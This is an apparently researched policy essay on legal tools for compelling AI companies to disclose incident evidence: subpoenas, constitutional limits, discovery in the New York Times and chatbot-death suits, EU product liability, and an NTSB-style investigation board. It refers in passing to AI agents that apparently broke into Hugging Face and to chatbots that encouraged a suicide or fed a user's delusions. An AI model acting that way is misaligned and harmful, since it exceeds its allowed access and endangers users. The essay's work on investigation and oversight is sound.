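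Alabama should be able to defend its requests about the July break-in under this standard if it can explain how they relate to possible deception of its consumers. Request 8 is harder to defend, because a concern somebody raised years ago about an unrelated test is weak evidence of whether OpenAI misled consumers in 2026. A court could narrow that request by date or subject and still enforce the rest of the subpoena.

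Companies have a strong argument that carelessly drafted requests are unreasonable, but this gives them little basis for resisting compelled disclosure in general. Keeping the documents confidential does not fix an excessive request, because the company still has to find and review them all. A legislature could avoid many disputes by specifying which records an authority may demand after each kind of incident. The authority would then only have to show that the incident had occurred, or was credibly suspected, and that the records it requested were on the list.

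Courts also block some demands that punish speech. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order barring the Texas attorney general from enforcing a demand for documents from Media Matters, a media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. An AI company could make a similar argument if an official who disliked its public statements subpoenaed it. But it would need evidence that the official was retaliating, and a documented break-in at another company would be an obvious alternative explanation.

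### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so AI companies could argue that a disclosure duty violates it by forcing them to speak about the dangers of their products.

The best precedent for challenging compelled disclosure may be *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a case about a California law on children's online safety. The law required companies to write reports assessing whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and to give the reports to the state on request. A federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied to the requirement to create them.

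A disclosure requirement can therefore still be open to a compelled-speech challenge even if the disclosures are confidential. However, the court was considering a duty to form and write down opinions on a contested subject. An activity log already exists, and a company can hand it over without expressing any view. If requiring companies to produce existing business records were generally unconstitutional compelled speech, ordinary subpoenas and tax audits would be unconstitutional too.

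The risk is greater for a rule that requires a developer to assess in writing whether its model poses a catastrophic risk than for one that requires dates, model versions and a factual account of what happened. A duty to disclose evidence can mostly avoid the problem if it requires existing records and leaves the conclusions to investigators.

Demanding the names of staff raises a separate First Amendment question. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members, who faced reprisals if named. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's employees are not members of a political association merely because they complained about a test. It would be stronger if the state demanded the names of people who had organised to criticise AI companies.

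### Trade secrets as property

Companies may also argue that the government takes their property when it makes them disclose trade secrets. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had submitted health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay the owner if it discloses them or lets competitors benefit from them.

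The result depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, it did so for data that the company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such guarantee before or after that period. From 1978 the law also specified how the agency might use and disclose companies' data, and Monsanto chose to submit its data anyway in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides.

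The takings argument is a weak one against showing evidence confidentially to an authority. Monsanto objected to competitors benefiting from its data and to the public seeing it, and the Court did not treat the agency's own safety review of the data as a taking. A trade secret also keeps most of its value when the few officials who read it are forbidden to pass it on. If a taking did occur, the usual remedy would be payment afterwards, which would not stop the investigation.

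The trade-secret argument is much stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure to a regulator. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. A rule that made AI companies publish complete training records after an incident could fail for the same reason. Clem Delangue's proposal to publish agents' traces is probably easier to defend, since much of a trace records an attack rather than a valuable business method, but companies would need a chance to remove trade secrets.

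Another lesson of *Monsanto* is that legislators should decide, before any evidence is collected, who may see it and what an investigator may later publish. If a law promises complete secrecy, the government may have to compensate the company in order to warn the public. If the law makes clear that safety findings may be published but weights and training methods may not, companies will know what to expect. Such a rule would not settle every case, because Monsanto submitted its later data in return for a licence, while an AI company that receives a subpoena gets nothing for complying.

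### Delay

None of these three limits gives a company a good reason to withhold the transcripts of a serious incident from an authority that requests them specifically and keeps them confidential. Attorney–client privilege may protect a lawyer's analysis of the incident, but the company cannot make an existing log privileged by sending it to its lawyers.

A company that would probably lose in court can still negotiate over a subpoena for months. If it refuses to comply, the attorney general generally has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and TNW notes that Alabama's subpoena states no penalty. Legislators who want evidence sooner could set a short deadline for a basic set of records, such as the logs of the affected runs, and fine companies for each day they are late. A company could still challenge the request, but only within a few days, and it would have to hand over any records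 it did not dispute in the meantime.

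## What courts order companies to disclose in lawsuits

California's suit against OpenAI lets the state use discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Discovery is already a kind of conditional disclosure duty. A claim filed in court triggers it, the opposing side receives the evidence, and a judge sets the safeguards.

### How discovery works

A plaintiff in a US federal court must allege facts that make the claim plausible, a standard the Supreme Court set out in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The plaintiff doesn't have to prove them yet. Defendants often ask the judge to postpone discovery until the court decides whether the complaint meets this standard.

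Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles each side to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the burden of producing the material against its likely benefit, and consider which side already has access to it. The last factor helps people who sue AI companies, because the company usually has nearly all the relevant information.

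Lawyers can request documents, inspect computer systems and question witnesses under oath in depositions. A protective order limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. If a company disobeys a discovery order, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, bar it from using certain evidence, or treat a disputed fact as proved against it.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

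The copyright litigation that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI shows how much of an AI company's records a US court will order it to disclose. In May 2024, the publishers requested the chat logs related to their content to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

OpenAI said it could not search its compressed archive without unpacking billions of conversations, so the parties agreed on a sample. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's number. In August the publishers picked the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to decompress them and remove names, contact details and identifying numbers.

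These samples had to be large because copying is rare. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. If chosen at random, 20 million conversations would be enough to estimate a rate of 0.001% to within about 14% of its true value. The 1.4 billion the publishers first wanted would have narrowed that to about 2%, but exposed 70 times as many conversations.

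In October 2025 the parties disagreed about who would search the sample. The publishers wanted all of it. OpenAI proposed to search for agreed terms and for word sequences that also appeared in the publishers' articles, and to hand over the matching conversations. For the rest, it would provide only labels describing how people had used ChatGPT.

OpenAI mainly objected that removing names does not make a conversation private. A user might describe their finances, immigration status or unpublished journalism in enough detail to embarrass or identify them. These users had no part in the lawsuit and no opportunity to object. OpenAI also complained that the court had protected the Times's own chats with OpenAI's models from disclosure for the same kind of reason.

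On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample anyway. Wang's *Order* found that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and the removal of identities were not enough to protect privacy. It also cited a copyright case against Anthropic in which another judge had ordered the production of a full sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to produce that sample, and that the other judge therefore never had to weigh the privacy objection.

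When OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, she explained that conversations that looked irrelevant could help show what ChatGPT was used for. This mattered because OpenAI's defence was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that Stein noted the sample was already tiny compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome option.

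The ruling is a strong precedent for access to logs, but a weaker one for giving investigators every log in a sample. OpenAI's defence made ordinary uses of ChatGPT relevant, but these would be irrelevant to most incident investigations. Incident investigators could usually rely on searches by the company, with spot checks of the logs it excluded. The publishers had good reason to distrust that method, because OpenAI, which they accused of copying, would have run the search for copies.

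### What happened after the ruling

The conversations OpenAI first produced were not very useful. On January 15, Wang told the company to redo its redactions and black out less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). The publishers complained that OpenAI had blacked out links to their websites (MediaPost, *Publishers Ask Judge to Sanction OpenAI*). Those links would have been among the best evidence of where an answer came from.

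In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. They could help show how the model behaved without the filter. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that the order required the parties to agree on how to remove identities from the logs.

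Besides alleging deletions, the publishers accuse OpenAI in their July sanctions motion of hiding its ability to search its data. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false", according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Among other things, the publishers want to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all.

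That request matters because OpenAI now uses the sample in its own defence. In a brief filed on October 23, it said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In a random sample, 24 cases are compatible with a true average of roughly 15 to 36 per 20 million. Missing conversations could be a much larger source of error. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. When Stein upheld the preservation order, he thought it reasonable to infer that users who were copying articles were more likely to delete their chats. If they were, the sample could understate the copying however carefully the expert counted.

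As of early November 2026, the publishers were waiting for a ruling on their motion for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide issues without a trial. There are 10.8 million works at stake, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The motion covers only the use of articles in training, so the court could decide it without settling how often ChatGPT reproduces them.

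### Training data, code and the people who understand them

OpenAI did not hand over its training data in the same way. In September 2024, its lawyers told Wang that the company had no tools to search the data efficiently, and proposed letting the publishers search it themselves on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. Wang ordered a version of this arrangement. The News Plaintiffs say in their sanctions motion that their representatives had to travel across the country repeatedly.

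This arrangement protects the data but leaves the investigators' work on the company's machines. In November 2024 the two sides argued over lost search results. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that a settings change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to rerun its searches. Even by that account, the inspectors lost work through a technical change they could not make themselves. Investigators should be able to save their queries and results where the company cannot alter them.

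The publishers now say the exercise rested on a false premise, because OpenAI could already search its training data and had done so. They cite sworn testimony by Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee. The key passages are blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot judge how well his testimony supports the accusation. Wang has also refused, at least for now, to make OpenAI produce the analyses of the subject that it conducted after the lawsuit began.

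US courts usually let experts read source code on an isolated computer and print short excerpts, but code is hard to interpret without help from people who know it. In this case, the plaintiffs also wanted OpenAI to explain Project Giraffe, which concerned ChatGPT's tendency to repeat its training text. OpenAI chose Monaco to speak for the company. He had reviewed the project's code and written some of it, but could not name the files offhand.

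Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*, found that Monaco had not prepared properly. Monaco estimated that he had spent two to five hours preparing. He had spoken only to lawyers, and he said more than 40 times that he did not know something. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang approved another three and a half hours of questioning and postponed a decision on sanctions.

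The publishers based their sanctions motion on testimony from the second deposition. A company must prepare its official witness with whatever information is reasonably available to it, including from other staff, and the witness's answers bind the company. The power to require such testimony is also useful in safety investigations, because an investigator who asks why a team ignored an alert needs the company to answer even if the engineer who received it has left.

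Wang has also ordered OpenAI to produce internal messages about training and the deletion of material from Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she rejected most of the company's claims that the messages were confidential legal advice. In March 2026 she also ordered OpenAI to produce portions of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman.

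### Suits over deaths linked to chatbots

Families suing over a death usually need far fewer conversations, but have sometimes struggled to get even those.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and given him information about methods. The conversations let them write a detailed complaint before discovery began. To prove that OpenAI had been careless, they would still need evidence from inside the company, such as safety tests of the model he used and messages about the decision to release it.

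OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that the excerpts in the complaint lacked context and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Adam to seek help. It filed the full transcripts under seal, which is understandable in a case about a teenager's suicide. The court could examine them, but the public could not check either side's account.

Discovery also applies to plaintiffs. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. A defendant may legitimately investigate other causes of a death, and friends or relatives might know about them. But a bereaved family could reasonably decide not to sue if it meant handing over recordings of a memorial.

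In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had withheld some of his last messages from her, calling them confidential trade secrets. The term fits poorly, because the company did not write the boy's messages, and the chatbot's replies reveal little about its design that other users could not observe. A protective order could have protected any remaining secrets.

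In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed toward trial. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. The parties did not disclose the terms, and without a trial the public could not see most of the evidence tested in court.

The murder of Suzanne Adams raises a different question because she was not the chatbot's user. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December and alleged that OpenAI had refused to give it the full conversation history. Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit later that month.

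Soelberg's estate has a simpler argument for access to his chats than Adams's estate does, because it represents the person who had them. But Adams's family needs the chats at least as much, and they might show whether the chatbot discussed her. Requiring companies to give a dead user's chats to the user's representatives would let relatives like the Raines and Garcia get them without a lawsuit. The families of third parties like Adams would still need a court or an investigator to obtain them.

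### Older cases about software

Courts had compelled access to complicated software long before these suits. *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013) concerned a 2005 Camry that sped out of control in Oklahoma, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. NASA had helped the US government study unintended acceleration in Toyotas and found no electronic cause. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, then spent well over a year studying Toyota's source code in a secure room. He testified that corrupted memory could stop a task in the throttle software and disable protections that should have caught the failure. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

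Barr's work is good evidence that a plaintiff's expert can investigate more deeply than a government review. It did not prove that every sudden acceleration had the same cause, and Toyota disputed his conclusions. His full report stayed confidential, though the public could read his testimony.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a murder defendant's experts get meaningful access, under a protective order, to the code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked the defendant to DNA evidence. The court reasoned that the defence could not properly challenge the program's reliability without the code. The developer had offered to let an expert read about 170,000 lines under supervision and take handwritten notes, with a $1 million penalty if secrets got out. At ten lines an hour, one person would have needed about eight and a half years to read it all. A defendant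 facing prison has a stronger right to challenge evidence than an ordinary plaintiff does, but anyone who has to test software they can only read faces the same practical problem.

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) concerned a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and injuring her boyfriend. Tesla said it could not find a key set of crash data. The plaintiffs hired a specialist who recovered data from the car's computer, including evidence that the car had sent the missing data to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

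The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in early 2026. The plaintiffs could recover evidence independently from the wrecked car, but most people harmed by a chatbot have no comparable source of evidence.

### The new rule in Europe

Most European countries have no equivalent of broad US discovery. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people harmed by defective products a more limited form of discovery. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

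Under Article 9, a claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim for compensation plausible. The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can take measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which would help when the evidence is a database of agent logs. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants.

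Under Article 10, if the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, but the defendant can rebut this presumption. The claimant must still show damage and a causal link to the defect, though the court can presume the link if the damage is typical of that defect. The court can also presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely.

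Member states must put these rules into national law by December 9, 2026, and have moved at different speeds. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The claimant would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

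A model released before the cut-off falls under the old law, which has no comparable disclosure rule. But under the directive's recitals, substantially modifying a product, including through a software update, counts as putting it on the market again. Companies and claimants will probably argue over which model updates are substantial. The company's change logs would be the obvious evidence, but the claimant may need the new disclosure rule to get them.

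The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. Article 3 covered only high-risk systems, but it would have let potential claimants ask a court for evidence before suing if the provider had already refused to give it to them. The court could also have ordered that the evidence be preserved.

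| | US federal discovery | Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Either side in a lawsuit | Claimant, and defendant in return | Claimant or potential claimant |
| What opens disclosure | A plausible complaint, in practice | Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible | Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible |
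| Whose evidence | The other side's; others' by subpoena | The other side's | That of providers and certain users of high-risk AI, even if not yet sued |
| If the company refuses | Further orders, costs, lost defences or facts treated as proved | Court presumes a defect | Court presumes a breach of the relevant duty of care |

The withdrawn rule would have been better for finding out whether there was a case. A family with a death certificate but no transcript may be unable to make its claim plausible, and it cannot use Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive to get the transcript first. Some countries have their own procedures for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit, and the directive leaves these in place. Unlike the withdrawn rule, the directive covers ordinary chatbots and does not require proof that the company was at fault.

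### One injury in two courts

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027. A man asks it whether he can take two medicines together, follows its answer, and suffers permanent kidney damage. He has his medical records and a screenshot of the last message. The rest of the conversation is on the company's servers.

If the man sues in a US federal court, the company may first argue that its terms of service require private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower. If he defeats that argument and a motion to dismiss, he can ask for the conversation, the model version, its test results on medical questions and similar complaints from other users. The company will probably object most to the last request. A judge could limit it to complaints about the same medicines, with names removed. His lawyers could also question the person who approved the release. If the company offers him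 enough money to settle, the case ends and the test results may stay in his lawyers' files.

In a German court applying the new directive, the screenshot and medical records might be enough to make his claim plausible. He could ask for the conversation and the safety tests, but would be unlikely to get US-style depositions or a search of every relevant mailbox. If the company refused to produce the tests, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. He would still need to link the defect to his injury, perhaps with a doctor's evidence that the combination of medicines typically damages kidneys.

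The German presumption could help him more than the documents would, because he would no longer have to prove a technical fault. But it could be worse for everyone else, because a company might rather lose one case than disclose tests showing that its chatbot often gives dangerous advice, especially if thousands of other people could use those tests to sue. A US judge's power to treat a fact as proved has the same weakness, but the judge can also keep ordering the company to produce the evidence. A safety authority shouldn't accept a presumption in place of the logs, because its purpose is to find the cause and prevent the next injury.

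### How well discovery works as a safety tool

Discovery has forced OpenAI to produce material it strongly wanted to keep private, and the people requesting it had a strong incentive to notice gaps. A regulator with hundreds of incidents to review might not have insisted on a second deposition of one unprepared witness. The threat of discovery can also influence companies that are never sued. It may encourage them to behave more carefully, but also to keep fewer records.

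Court-ordered disclosure is far too slow to contain an incident. Nearly 20 months passed between the publishers' request for logs in May 2024 and Stein's ruling. According to the publishers' July 2026 motion, the evidence it concerns was the subject of at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. A company may replace its model several times before such a dispute ends.

Litigation can also be expensive. The Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies, including a separate case against Perplexity. A family can sometimes hire lawyers who are paid only if they win, but those lawyers have to choose cases likely to bring in enough money, so serious incidents with small or uncertain damages may go uninvestigated.

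Lawsuits are even less likely to produce disclosure about near misses, because a US federal court requires a plaintiff with an actual or imminent injury. If OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in July 2026 but failed to break into Hugging Face, there might have been no one who could sue. The EU directive is poorly suited even to a claim over the actual break-in, because it compensates individuals and excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. A legislature that wants to learn from near misses therefore has to give an authority the power to request evidence independently of any lawsuit.

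Discovery also tends to focus on the question that decides the lawsuit. The publishers obtained millions of chatbot conversations to measure copying. Some of those conversations might show the chatbot helping someone plan a crime, but a protective order that limits use of the evidence to the litigation could stop the publishers' experts from reporting a pattern of such help to a safety agency.

US courts generally let the public see the documents on which judges base their decisions, so some evidence becomes public. In September 2026, the court in the New York Times copyright case against OpenAI unsealed records in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that AI products posed an "existential threat" to publishers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). However, most evidence that the parties exchange never enters a public court file, and a settlement can keep it private.

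Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act prohibits court orders that conceal a public hazard. A narrower rule for AI could let either side's experts report evidence of a serious danger to a designated authority, even under a protective order and after a settlement. The authority would have to keep the evidence confidential. Defendants might be less willing to settle, because a settlement would no longer keep the evidence from the authority. But the plaintiff could still be compensated, and the model would be more likely to be fixed for other people who use it.

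## Choosing the investigator and limiting how findings are used

An investigator who can punish a company is better able to demand its evidence but less likely to get frank answers from its staff. Legislators therefore have to decide who investigates and how the findings may be used together. They can also choose more than one investigator, since a single failure can justify both a safety inquiry and a prosecution.

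### The candidates

A company investigating its own incident lacks independence, but its engineers know the systems, already have the logs and can start within hours. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page account of the July break-in covers events from before the attack to the days after it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the investigation "thorough", which may be true, but readers cannot tell which transcripts OpenAI left out. Companies sometimes revise their accounts in ways that make them look worse, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but nobody could have forced Anthropic to do so.

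A contractor that the company picks can be just as skilled and somewhat more independent. METR and Redwood Research wrote 91 pages on the break-in, though OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the AI companies control the scope, terms and timing of such work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so contractors will soon be more common. An auditor who already works for a company is a poor choice to investigate its next accident, since one question will be why the auditor missed the problem.

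A regulator can compel evidence and then order repairs. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares incident reporting in nine US industries, warns that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. A regulator may also have to investigate its own decision. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government to approve each advanced model before release. If an approved model then caused a disaster, the approval would be one of the decisions that led to it.

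Prosecutors have the strongest powers, but they ask whether somebody broke the law, and a serious failure can happen without a crime. Employees who fear prosecution can also invoke the Fifth Amendment and refuse to answer questions. Both problems are milder when state attorneys general bring civil cases.

Congress can investigate too. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in, with answers due on October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas there will be (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hearings are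 valuable because they put executives under oath in public, but their subjects change with the majority, and they are a bad place to analyse transcripts.

A standing accident board neither writes the rules nor punishes anyone for breaking them. It has to keep expensive experts on staff between accidents, and it investigates more slowly than the company would.

| Investigator | Independence | Skill | Speed | Legal power | Trust |
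|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | None | Highest | Days to weeks | Only over its own staff | Low among outsiders |
| Contractor it picks | Limited by the contract | High | Weeks to months | None | Depends on the terms |
| Regulator | Good, except about its own decisions | Varies | Months | Strong | Staff may fear fines |
| Prosecutor | Good | Strong on evidence, weaker on AI | Often years | Strongest | High among victims, low among staff |
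| Accident board | Good, if a statute protects it | High, if funded | First facts in weeks, causes in a year or more | Subpoenas but no penalties | Potentially high on both sides |

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for an accident board. The president appoints its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can subpoena witnesses and records, and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. It can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but it can recommend changes, which the Federal Aviation Administration and the industry may decline to make.

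With roughly 400 employees, the NTSB cannot know every engine and cockpit in detail, so it relies on experts from the companies involved. The FAA takes part by right, and the NTSB can invite the airline, the manufacturer or the pilots' union to become "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers help collect facts under the direction of NTSB staff. A party's representatives may not be lawyers or act for insurers or people claiming damages, although a witness can bring a lawyer to an interview. Parties may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board votes on the probable cause.

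Wei and Heim note that companies want to be parties to an investigation partly because this gives them early access to information about the accident. The NTSB can take that access away. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published its own claims about what had happened, though Tesla said it had withdrawn.

An AI board could use this system almost unchanged. After the July break-in, board staff would have directed OpenAI's engineers to extract the transcripts and Hugging Face's to supply the server records. But a party learns what the evidence shows long before the people it harmed do, which gives it time to prepare its defence. This weakness would be greater in AI than in aviation, because only a few companies train frontier models and most independent experts have worked for one of them or depend on one for access.

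Federal law bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The NTSB reads this as covering the board's own report, which contains its analysis and probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports, which courts can admit. The law also forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings. It publishes a transcript of the relevant parts instead, usually along with the other factual material. A court can order a recording disclosed to the parties in a lawsuit only if it finds that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, and only under a protective order.

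The international rule is broader. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Countries can still prosecute or sue, but they must keep those proceedings separate from the safety investigation.

The rule restricting publication of cockpit recordings is a poor guide for AI transcripts. It exists because pilots are recorded while they work and would reasonably object to having their last words broadcast on the news. That concern doesn't apply to an agent's chain of thought. Messages between the engineers who ran the test are more like a cockpit recording, and investigators could publish the relevant passages without names.

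### Candour against accountability

If an engineer at an AI company saw an alert before an incident and decided it was harmless, an investigator needs to know why. But if her answer can be used in a lawsuit, her employer's lawyers will tell her to say as little as possible, and other companies won't learn that such alerts can look harmless.

Limiting how findings are used also helps investigators write honestly. They often have to name a probable cause on evidence that would not satisfy a court. If their conclusions decided who paid damages, companies would fight over every sentence, and investigators would spend months testifying.

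Limiting the use of official findings burdens victims, who have to prove the cause again with their own experts. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, that took one expert well over a year, but the repetition was worthwhile because he reported software faults that a government study had not found. A rule that made the official report conclusive could have ended that case.

Deterrence is the better argument for accountability. The NTSB can leave blame aside because the FAA regulates airlines and courts award damages against them. AI developers in the United States have no equivalent of the FAA. Companies might ignore a board that could only make recommendations, even if its reports were excellent. If its investigation also shielded them from lawsuits, they would have less reason to prevent the next accident. Wei and Heim found that systems that let the public report to regulators have improved product safety,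 especially where the regulator can act on the reports.

They also found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs, and they suggest building separate systems. Aviation did this for near misses. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for the FAA and removes the names of those who report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but crimes and accidents are not eligible.

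For AI, a sensible division would protect only material the investigation creates. The board's conclusions and the engineer's interview could not be used in damages suits. Protecting interviews goes further than American aviation law, though Annex 13 also restricts the disclosure of witness statements. Victims could still question the engineer under oath and use discovery to obtain the alert, the transcripts and her messages from May, which all existed before the investigation. Anyone who destroyed logs or lied to the board would lose the protection.

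This would make her somewhat more candid, but perhaps not much, since she could still have to answer the same questions in a deposition. Nobody has measured how much of aviation's safety record comes from its evidence rules rather than better aircraft, training and regulation. Under the modest version, victims lose little if the theory about candour is wrong.

### Two boards that struggled

Congress created the US Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate accidents at industrial plants. Like the NTSB, it can issue subpoenas but cannot regulate, and a similar rule bars the use of its conclusions in damages suits. But it does not make companies parties to its investigations, and it has had more trouble getting evidence from them.

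After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, its owner, Transocean, refused to comply with the board's subpoenas and argued that the accident was outside the board's jurisdiction. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion, and the board published its final volumes in 2016. An AI board with a vaguely worded jurisdiction could be delayed as long, and a developer might release several generations of models in that time.

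The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 with members from government and from companies such as Google. Biden's order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered federal networks. The board instead began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never published a review of SolarWinds.

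The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best work was its review of a breach at Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board reported in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key, and later realised that it had no good evidence for it. It corrected the public account only after the board had asked about it repeatedly, and might not have done so if it had been the only investigator.

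Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, but it sells a lot of software to the government, so refusing would have been awkward. The board could not have compelled a company that relied less on government sales to cooperate. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. The board never published that review, and by late July 2026 the department had not revived it.

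A statute would have made the board harder to abolish, but it would not have fully protected its members. President Trump removed NTSB member Alvin Brown in May 2025, and the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. The best remaining safeguards are fixed duties, a separate budget, and a publication requirement that continues when members change.

### Proposals for an AI board

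Researchers at first mostly wanted a place to send reports. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After the July break-in, Arnold and Llerena wanted a federal investigator with compulsory powers.

The bill Markey introduced in September 2026 is the closest to the NTSB model. According to Johnson, it would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five members on five-year terms, at most three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight, but would not assign legal fault.

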